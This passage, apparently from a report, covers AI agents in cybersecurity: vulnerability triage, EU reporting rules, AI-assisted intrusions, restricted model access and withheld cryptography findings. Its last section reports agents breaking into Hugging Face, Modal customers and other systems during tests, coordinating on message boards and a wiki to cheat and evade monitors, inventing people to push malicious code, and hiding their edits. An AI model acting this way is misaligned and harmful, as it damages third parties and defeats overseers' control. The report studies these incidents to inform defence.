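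The result depends on accurate ranking. If the agent wrongly marks one reachable flaw in ten as unreachable, about ten dangerous flaws a year will stay in the backlog. The ranking also becomes outdated when the network changes. A new remote connection for a pump supplier could expose flaws that had been harmless for years, so the agent should rank the whole backlog again whenever the utility adds such a connection.

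Isolation can deal with many flaws at once. Suppose 90 of the 360 are in an old server that stores past readings. Blocking all its connections except the one that receives data might take an afternoon and keep attackers from reaching most of the flaws, whereas repairing all 90 would take nine months. The office would lose direct access to the readings, and a technician's infected laptop could still reach the server if plugged in beside it. Nozomi Networks therefore recommends measuring the time until a risk is under control, whether through an installed patch or a verified substitute such as isolation.

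Evidence of actual attacks should also affect the order of repairs. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Attackers may exploit more, since many of the flaws are new. A plant that can make 120 repairs a year should still put any flaw already under attack near the front of its repair list.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

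Since September 2026, Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the European Union to report a vulnerability in their product when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

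Severe security incidents that affect a product follow the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, with a final report due a month after the notification.

An agent's discovery of a flaw does not by itself trigger the duty to report under Article 14. If the maker of the utility's remote-access server had 360 confirmed flaws and no sign of attacks, it would have nothing to report. If attackers then used the login mistake, the maker would have 24 hours to send a warning, even if a patch was months away. An agent could help by matching signs of an attack to a finding already in the backlog, but a false match could lead the maker to warn authorities and customers about an attack that never happened.

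The American utility has no reporting duty under the Act because it only uses the product, but it may benefit from the warning if the maker also sells in Europe. The Act's wider requirements for secure products, including duties to repair vulnerabilities, apply from December 2027.

### Whether repair can catch up

Agents could plausibly soon repair flaws as quickly as they find them. They already write fixes that OpenSSL accepts, and companies using them patched thousands of flaws in weeks. Checking code before release should also leave fewer flaws to repair later. CERT-EU expects the current surge in discoveries to shrink the stock of old vulnerabilities, because each one only has to be found and fixed once. Nozomi Networks says AI tools have also cut the hours its researchers spend on each vulnerability, from checking a finding to preparing the public notice, by about 60%.

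If the imaginary plant achieved the same saving on repairs, its engineers could complete 25 a month instead of 10. The backlog after a year would be 180 instead of 360, but it would keep growing until the plant reached 40 repairs a month.

Repairs may still be slow when agents write the fixes, because each fix must also be tested and installed. Suppose a utility's next planned shutdown of its SCADA server is 16 weeks away, the vendor takes two weeks to write a fix, and testing takes four. The update is ready after six weeks and then waits ten more. If an agent writes the fix instantly and halves the testing time, the update is ready after two weeks, but the utility still installs it in week 16 unless it can move the shutdown earlier.

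The evidence so far supports expecting fast repair where one company controls the code, tests and machines, as with many cloud services. It gives much less reason to expect this in volunteer projects, where a few people must approve every change, or in plants that can stop only at planned times. Better software alone will not shorten the wait for a planned stop, but a second SCADA server would, because operators could keep working on one while an engineer updated the other.

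## Whether agents help defenders more than attackers

An agent that finds a login flaw in a water utility's remote-access server could help the utility fix it or help an intruder exploit it, which makes the capability dual use. Better agents could make the utility safer or less safe, depending largely on whether the utility or intruders act first on what their agents find. Intruders were already using AI against real organisations by the end of 2025.

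### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered many of the intruder's files and asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the attack on one victim, the water and drainage utility for metropolitan Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

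The intruder used two commercial products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office, identified it as a route towards operational technology, and rated it a valuable target. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords on the server, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the plant.

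AI gave this intruder speed and knowledge. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and used only publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that such work took hours instead of days or weeks, a judgement based on experience because nobody saw the same intruder work without AI. The knowledge to recognise the gateway may have mattered more than the speed, since someone who knew nothing about industrial systems might have copied the billing records and left without noticing that server.

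The files can't show what would have happened if a password had worked. Dragos argues that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough, but it sells monitoring for industrial networks and so has an interest in making that argument. Its other main conclusion, that the AI contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment, is more persuasive because it is less helpful to its sales.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

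The Monterrey intruder had to get through an office network first, but an attacker can skip that stage if the plant's controllers are connected directly to the internet. In August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of attacks on such controllers in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The warning's official number is AA26-231A (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*).

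The attackers used internet scanning services to find poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States, and used AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory and program. They targeted every generation of the S7 series, including safety controllers, which shut down a process when it becomes dangerous.

Here too, the attackers relied on known flaws, weak or factory-set logins and a public software library that engineers use for legitimate work, and AI did not supply a new way in. The agencies say AI dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to turn this public material into working scripts, and helps attackers adapt when defenders respond. The agencies give no measurements to support this and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated.

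They also do not name an attacker, say how many victims there were or report any physical damage. They believe the attackers are probably testing their tools and studying plants to disrupt them later. A utility should take that seriously, but it is a judgement about intentions, and attackers who never go on to disrupt a plant could behave the same way.

### Google's exploit_agent case

In Monterrey, a person directed the AI throughout. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had automated the whole process with a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the researchers found the system on a server its operator had left exposed, together with data stolen from victims.

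The system used several agents and language models to continuously compare popular web software before and after each security update, work out which flaw the update had fixed, write an exploit and run it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack to run from start to finish without a person involved.

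Google's own reports from earlier in the year suggest that this happened quickly. In September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. SiliconANGLE describes the nearest case at that time, a theft of login details. A person broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then left the scanning and collecting to agents, which fixed their own technical problems.

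exploit_agent operates without a person only once it is running. Somebody had to build it, and its settings include a note on where the user should enter the keys for the language models. That note and other comments in the code are in Russian, but anyone can write or copy a comment in Russian, and Google did not name a group or a state. The stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The case is therefore good evidence about automated attacks on public websites but provides little evidence about attacks on industrial plants.

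### The argument for arming defenders

If attackers already have useful agents, it seems to follow that defenders should have better ones. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Defenders get capable agents before attackers do.
2. Their agents find the flaws that attackers would use.
3. Fixes for those flaws reach working systems in time.
4. Attackers gain less than defenders from the same tools.

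An invented example shows how finding and fixing combine. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers would use and repair 90% of those in time. The share still open is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%.

If they repair only 20% in time, it is

1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 84%.

The agents are equally good in both cases. Even an agent that found every flaw would improve the slower organisation's result only from 84% to 80%. Doubling its repair rate to 40% would lower it to 68%.

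Fixing most flaws can still leave most networks open to attack, because an attacker may need only one. If the utility had ten such flaws, each with an independent 28% chance of staying open, the chance that it closed all ten would be 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. The utility would still need firewalls between the office and the plant, however good its agents were.

### Whether defenders get agents first

AI companies can give defenders a head start because they decide who uses a new model first. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to early partners but not to the public. But the Monterrey intruder was using commercial models months before that, and exploit_agent ran partly on frontier models, the most advanced available.

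Attackers also use software written for security testers. Riley reports that between late August and early October 2026, one attacker scanned organisations across Asia with a customised version of PentAGI, the open-source testing agent that Conde and colleagues had evaluated on practice websites. Another used a similar system, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector.

Supporters of early access can reply that selected defenders still get the strongest models first. This helps against attacks that require such a model, such as those that depend on a subtle flaw in a well-tested browser. It helps much less against an attacker who only has to guess a default password. Large software companies therefore gain more from a head start than a utility with exposed controllers does.

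### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Agents searching the same code often find the same flaws, so a defender can find and fix a flaw that an attacker would otherwise exploit. In a possible example from Google's May 2026 tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI. The group thought that finding the exploit early may have prevented its use.

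Defenders still miss many vulnerabilities. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not separate flaws that AI found from the rest, and better detection would also raise it.

The bigger problem for the utility is that agents may be looking in the wrong place. An agent that reads source code will miss a gateway protected by one password or a controller open to the internet, because neither is a mistake in the code. That may partly explain why attackers had exploited so few of the published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, though quick patching may also have kept them out.

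An agent testing the utility's own network could quickly find the password and the exposed controller. The second premise is therefore plausible if owners use agents to check their own settings and connections, but weaker if most of the effort goes into searching more code.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can now exploit software flaws within days of their announcement. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before the company knew about them. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley reports that another campaign began four days after the announcement and hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe that the attackers in this campaign also used language models to produce their exploits. In one victim's network, the attacker gained domain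 administrator rights within minutes.

Fixes can reveal flaws to attackers. Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to work from patches than to hunt for unknown flaws, because a patch narrows down the code they have to study. Every fix that a defender's agent produces would then also show a system like exploit_agent where to look for a flaw.

The earlier example can include this effect. Suppose attackers would have found ten flaws in a plant's software by themselves. Defenders find eight of these and 72 others, and the makers publish fixes for all 80. Attackers manage to turn one in ten of the 72 other fixes into a working exploit. The number of usable flaws then depends on how many fixes the plant installs in time:

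| Flaws that attackers can use | Plant installs 90% of fixes | Plant installs 20% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| From the ten they would have found anyway | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Learned from published fixes | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Total | 3.5 | 14.2 |

If defenders had not searched at all, attackers would have had ten usable flaws at each plant. The search makes the fast plant much safer and the slow one less safe.

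The assumption that attackers can use one fix in ten is a guess. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were probably written by AI, and most did not work. If attackers could use only one fix in fifty, the slow plant would have 9.6 usable flaws and be slightly better off than without the search.

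Attackers would keep searching even if defenders stopped. Suppose attackers' agents improved until they could find 40 flaws without help, and defenders still found 80 flaws, including 32 of those 40. At one exploit per ten fixes, the slow plant would have about 37 usable flaws if defenders searched and 40 if they didn't. The case for defenders finding flaws first gets stronger as attackers get better at finding them independently.

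The example also leaves out ways of protecting a machine without patching it, such as a firewall rule or isolation, which count as repair if they work. Fast repair is also possible at some utilities. After attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with technical help. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, reports that the teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems stayed in operation. She doesn't give the number of flaws or the repair times, and it is unclear how much of the work involved old controllers rather than ordinary office software.

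### What attackers gain

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can give an agent the source code, the network plan and a safe copy to test on. One good fix can protect every customer of a product. Defenders also don't need to hide, while attackers usually do, and Google found that attack systems running without restraint leave many traces that make them easier to detect.

Attackers have an advantage because they can tolerate more mistakes. If nine out of ten exploits fail, an attacker can still use the tenth, but a single bad update could stop a utility's pumps. Attackers also don't need approval or a planned shutdown. The cases in Monterrey and the United States suggest that AI can replace some of the specialist knowledge that used to limit who attacked a plant.

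Agents also let attackers try more targets. Suppose an attacker working by hand tries 100 utilities a year and gets into ten. Defenders then close 72% of the flaws that the attacker would use, and the success rate falls in proportion, to 2.8%. If agents let the attacker try 400 utilities, they will get into

400 × 0.028 = 11.2,

slightly more than before. In general, an attacker makes up for the defenders' work by trying 1/0.28, or 3.6, times as many targets. Where 84% of the flaws stay open, 1.2 times as many is enough.

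More attempts should also produce more warnings. A large company with a security team on duty all night can act on them, and may well be better off overall. The imaginary utility has one specialist, who may not see the alerts until morning. Agents are therefore likely to help defenders who were already well protected, and could widen the gap in security between them and small operators.

### Restricted access

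Requests from defenders and attackers are hard to tell apart by their content, since either might ask a model to find and prove a flaw in a login page. AI companies therefore also check who is asking.

According to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), about fifty Project Glasswing partners had access to Mythos Preview in early April, and Anthropic expanded the group in June. No one outside the group had access to the model.

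OpenAI's version, Daybreak, has two tiers for defenders whose identity and purpose the company has verified. Daybreak Blue gives them its mainline models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to release its Astra model widely but at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, because Astra had reached what the company calls a critical level of cyber risk.

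Anthropic has since combined public release with restricted access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to the general public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The utility could use Fable immediately for ordinary work such as summarising maintenance records, but Fable's safeguards might block a legitimate request to prove that the gateway has a flaw. To avoid that, it would have to apply for Mythos or hire a security firm that already had access.

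Giving more organisations access helps more defenders but also gives thieves more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its access. The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. The provider can reduce the damage by watching for unusual use and closing stolen accounts quickly, so a large programme needs monitoring as well as careful vetting.

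### How long a head start lasts

Restricting access to a model loses most of its value once an equally capable open-weight model appears, because anyone can run the open-weight model without its maker's safeguards. Exploit_agent already used both commercial models and models hosted on its operator's own machines.

The lag between the best restricted models and the best open-weight ones varies by task. Booz Allen's index gives a rough idea of the lag for attacks on company networks. On its measure of progress through a network, an open-weight model helped China close more than half of the gap between its best score and Claude Mythos's August score between August and October. The lag on that test was therefore more than two months, but the rest of the gap could easily close within a year.

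Officials and companies also expect AI-powered attacks on advanced systems soon. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement in June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Both warnings are predictions, and some of the companies sell the defences they recommend.

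A few months may be plenty of time for a browser maker and almost none for a plant. Suppose the utility can update its SCADA server only during a planned stop every 26 weeks, and the next stop is equally likely to fall in any of those weeks. A fix takes six weeks to write and test after an agent finds the flaw. The table shows the chance that the utility installs the fix before attackers have an equally good model:

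| Head start | Search begins on the first day | Search begins eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 27% | 0% |
| 26 weeks | 77% | 46% |

If the search starts on the first day, the fix is ready in week 6. With a 13-week head start, a stop helps only if it comes in the remaining seven weeks, a chance of 7/26, or 27%. If the search starts eight weeks late, that chance falls to zero.

Plant specialists did start late. Anthropic announced its programme for critical infrastructure on 8 October, six months after Glasswing began, although Hitachi, which makes industrial equipment, had joined Glasswing in June. The delay matters less for flaws in a product than for weaknesses in one plant. A maker of SCADA software with a capable agent can find a flaw and send the fix to every customer, but its staff will not notice that one utility has left a pump controller open to the internet.

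The best argument for restricting access to these agents is that it gives makers of widely used software time to fix vulnerabilities. The argument is much weaker if operators of old equipment have to wait for access, since they need the most time. A sensible programme would admit specialists in operational technology on the first day, even if small utilities could not each have their own account.

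### Help for small utilities

Several groups offered small operators help in the autumn of 2026:

| Offer | Who can benefit | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Water and power utilities, local government, small banks and others | $1 billion in credit for Daybreak models, plus training and technical support |
| Anthropic, October | Customers of eleven partner companies | Claude models, engineers on site and research on threats, all through the partners |
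| Accenture, Dragos and SANS, October | Up to 500 American utilities with annual revenue below $100 million | Security tools, help installing them and staff training |
| A new support group, November | Water utilities in 26 states | Free cybersecurity help |

OpenAI's offer is the largest, but it is credit for the company's own products, and OpenAI wants customers to use the credit within six months. A utility can spend it on an agent that finds and ranks flaws, but not on a second engineer to repair them. OpenAI is also running a trial with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an organisation that helps public bodies deal with cyberattacks. The trial includes help with checking findings and coordinating repairs, which may be more useful to a small utility than the credit. OpenAI has not said how many utilities are taking part.

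Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program works through companies that operators already hire or buy from. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) lists Dragos and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation among the founding partners. Nozomi Networks also joined. This suits a utility with no AI staff, because the partners' specialists know what a controller does and can choose a safe time to test it.

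Anthropic itself says that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the company has not said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting service.

The offer from Accenture, Dragos and SANS is smaller but includes people's time. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that the three are investing $10 million, which comes to $20,000 for each of 500 utilities. They estimate that 97% of American utilities fall below the programme's revenue limit. Even if all 500 were water systems, the programme would reach only about 1% of the country's community water systems.

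Rural water systems can also get help from a new group that connects them with free resources (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). In August, the volunteer initiative DEF CON Franklin said it would pay security companies to protect rural water systems, and it was seeking charitable grants to fund the work. But its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

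*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) also calls for federal support, with stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. That division makes sense because a large utility can hire people to act on an agent's findings. A town with two operators might gain more from one visit by an engineer who disconnects its controllers from the internet than from a year's free use of the best model.

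### Withholding a discovery: the cryptography findings

AI companies can restrict what they publish as well as who uses their models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had independently exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws are mathematical and do not come from one program's code, so they may affect many products, and no single maker can fix them with an ordinary patch.

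The two companies reported the findings to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent people from using the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

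Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws because defenders already have a replacement. NIST's post-quantum standards, developed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the old algorithms' weaknesses. The utility can switch to them without knowing how an attack on the old algorithms works, whereas an attacker would benefit from the details immediately.

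Anthropic made a different choice in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing these details carried less risk because neither attack affected any system in use.

Publication lets outsiders check a result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK was easy to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. More subtle attacks need a mathematical proof, and even if a computer has checked the proof, an expert often has to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public can't make any of these checks on the December findings, but Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid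 after a briefing from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

Official warnings left the size of the danger unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two government notices from 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the NSA alone described a "significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive data in the other. Both could be true if an attack is possible but difficult, or if it affects only some systems, but system owners can't tell from the notices which is the case.

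The methods may also not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and the two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently of each other, so a third group could find them too. Keeping the methods secret is useful only if system owners replace the old cryptography in the meantime. The two companies plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

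The utility will probably take longer, since some of its older equipment may not support the new standards. Without the names of the weak algorithms, it can't tell whether to start with the engineers' remote connections or with the signatures that prove a controller's software is genuine. It can already list where it uses each algorithm, ask its suppliers which devices they can upgrade, and put the rest behind a gateway that supports the new standards.

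## When an agent exceeds its authorisation

In 2026, several AI agents broke into computer systems without being asked to, mostly during tests of their hacking ability by AI companies or a government institute. The cases differ in what the testers told the agents, what the agents were able to do and whose rules they broke.

### Instruction, permission, authorisation and intent

Suppose the water utility hires a firm that uses an agent to test its gateway. Besides the agent's permissions and the utility's authorisation, two more things matter. The instruction is the text the firm gives the agent, and the intent is what the firm, as the agent's operator, wanted it to do. Any two of the four can come apart:

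| What comes apart | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction and permission | The firm tells the agent to leave the billing database alone, but the agent's account can open it |
| Instruction and authorisation | The firm's list of targets includes an internet address that the utility gave up last year and a dentist now uses |
| Instruction and intent | The firm asks for an engineer's password, expecting the agent to look for a flaw in the server. The agent emails the engineer and poses as the help desk |
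| Permission and authorisation | A password from the gateway also opens the pump supplier's server, and the supplier has agreed to nothing |
| Permission and intent | The firm gives the agent a shared folder for its reports, and the agent uses it to swap messages with another client's agent |
| Authorisation and intent | The utility has agreed to a test of its mail server, which the firm planned for next month. The agent tests it today |

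A firewall can enforce only permissions. A court will mostly ask what the owner agreed to and what the operator knew and intended. Someone judging whether the agent is safe to use will ask whether it stayed within the limits its operator intended, including unwritten ones. The early test of the mail server is not an intrusion, because the utility agreed to it, but the firm still has an agent that departs from the plan.

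### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym at the time, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had left off the filters it applies to released models because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store.

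According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started two months earlier, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store, turning it into a message board. They needed no exploit, because OpenAI had given them credentials for the store so that they could install software. Those credentials also allowed them to leave notes, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

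OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but those in charge of the repair had not understood what the message board was for.

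The agents rebuilt the board the next day, regained internet access and began looking for ExploitGym answers on outside services. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, using previously unknown flaws and login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the only customer assets the agents reached were answers to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym.

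Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert because agents had gained administrator rights over one of its research clusters. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and the two realised they were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved, an internal research prototype.

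On 9 July an agent searching for answers also entered the system of a customer of the cloud company Modal, found nothing useful and used the system as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed the case on 28 July, after Hugging Face's technical account had mentioned an unnamed third party. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own platform was unharmed. So the controls permitted the agent's first step, but the customer had plainly not agreed to host an attack on another company. OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

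Some of the agents raised the question of authorisation in their written reasoning. One described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on for the sake of the task. Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, and then treated the message as authorisation, which only Hugging Face could have given. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

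The intrusion gained the agents nothing. Most already had the correct flags from other cheating, but they had read the test's public documentation and concluded that the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate its models' behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to roughly the week of the breach, excluded the compromise of its own cluster and gave the investigators a few days on site. Most of the detailed account therefore comes from OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, though Hugging Face's separate investigation supports the central facts.

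### The AI Security Institute's tests

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had already gone on for three days.

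AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of another of the agent's files opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and contacted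 the people affected.

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public offers of collaboration and directions to accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this if each run started without anything left by earlier runs.

AISI and OpenAI describe the instructions differently. AISI says one cause was that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using the open internet in this way. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, OpenAI said the prompt forbade both of its agent's actions. If OpenAI is right, its agent broke an explicit instruction that no technical control enforced, which is more worrying than exceeding an unstated limit.

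### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic found its own cases by searching old records. It disclosed three on 30 July and a fourth in September, all from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. They told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. The instruction seemed to cover the target and the open connection made the attack possible, but the company's owner did not know about the test.

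In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to.

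Nobody noticed the incidents while they were happening. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later searched 481 million without finding another as serious. It notified the affected organisations and gave METR wider access than OpenAI had given, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Wikis, government websites and a hundred notices

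On 4 September independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. For roughly two months the agents used it to exchange advice on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors, making more than 15,000 edits. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents did not bypass any access controls. But the owner's objection was obvious once moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by pointing the others to a backup page. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode.

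The researcher Kenneth DeGraff told Fortune (2026) that other agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to take data from an FBI crime statistics website. The statistics were meant for the public, so the harm was slight, but finding an exposed key does not give an agent authorisation to use it.

Later in September, Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, reported that OpenAI's agents had probed data providers' websites for flaws during routine work fetching public data, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*. This finding matters because nobody had asked these agents to hack anything, whereas the agents in the July incidents were taking hacking tests. Australia also disclosed that month that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information.

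By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved on their systems. Four were Australian government bodies, as Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The notices came from a review of about 50 petabytes of data. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that some models had used the internet in unintended ways or lacked "the ideal restrictions". The company still considers Hugging Face the most severe case. The total covers every organisation notified, which may include many where an agent only posted unwanted messages, so it is a poor measure of how many suffered a break-in.

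### Two hard cases

An agent was sent to find old Canadian divorce records. When the website blocked it, it tested the site for flaws.

A block withdraws the website owner's agreement to that way of getting a record, at least until someone asks. It does not always mean that the owner objects to someone having the record, because websites also block automated visitors for routine reasons, such as too many requests in a minute. An archive clerk might have sent a copy the same afternoon if asked. Looking for a flaw is an attempt to get around the owner's decision, even if the agent finds none. The task was lawful, and the operator may well have wanted the records badly enough to welcome another source, but neither fact could authorise tests of somebody else's website.

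In the second case, agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems. The two companies dispute whether Anthropic's bug bounty rules allowed this.

The dispute is about what the owner agreed to. A bug bounty is an unusual kind of authorisation because a company offers it in advance to strangers. Its terms must specify which systems are open to testing and how far a tester may go after getting in, since proving that a vulnerability gives access is different from reading the files it exposes. Software run by an outside supplier adds a difficulty because the company can authorise tests only of its own systems. A tester who is unsure should ask before going further and make the agent wait for the answer.

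### Misaligned goals or badly designed tests

One explanation of these incidents is misalignment, meaning that training gave the agents goals or habits their makers did not want. The rival explanation is that people told the agents to hack, gave them impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and did not monitor them.

OpenAI's records support the view that training can lead agents to exceed their authorisation. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the systems around them and communicated without authorisation increasingly often. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. This earned a high reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. Differences between models also support this view. Five models in AISI's tests took no unsanctioned action, and some of OpenAI's agents refused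 to join the attack on Hugging Face, so the conditions alone did not determine what an agent did. In some of AISI's runs, the agent targeted outside parties even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

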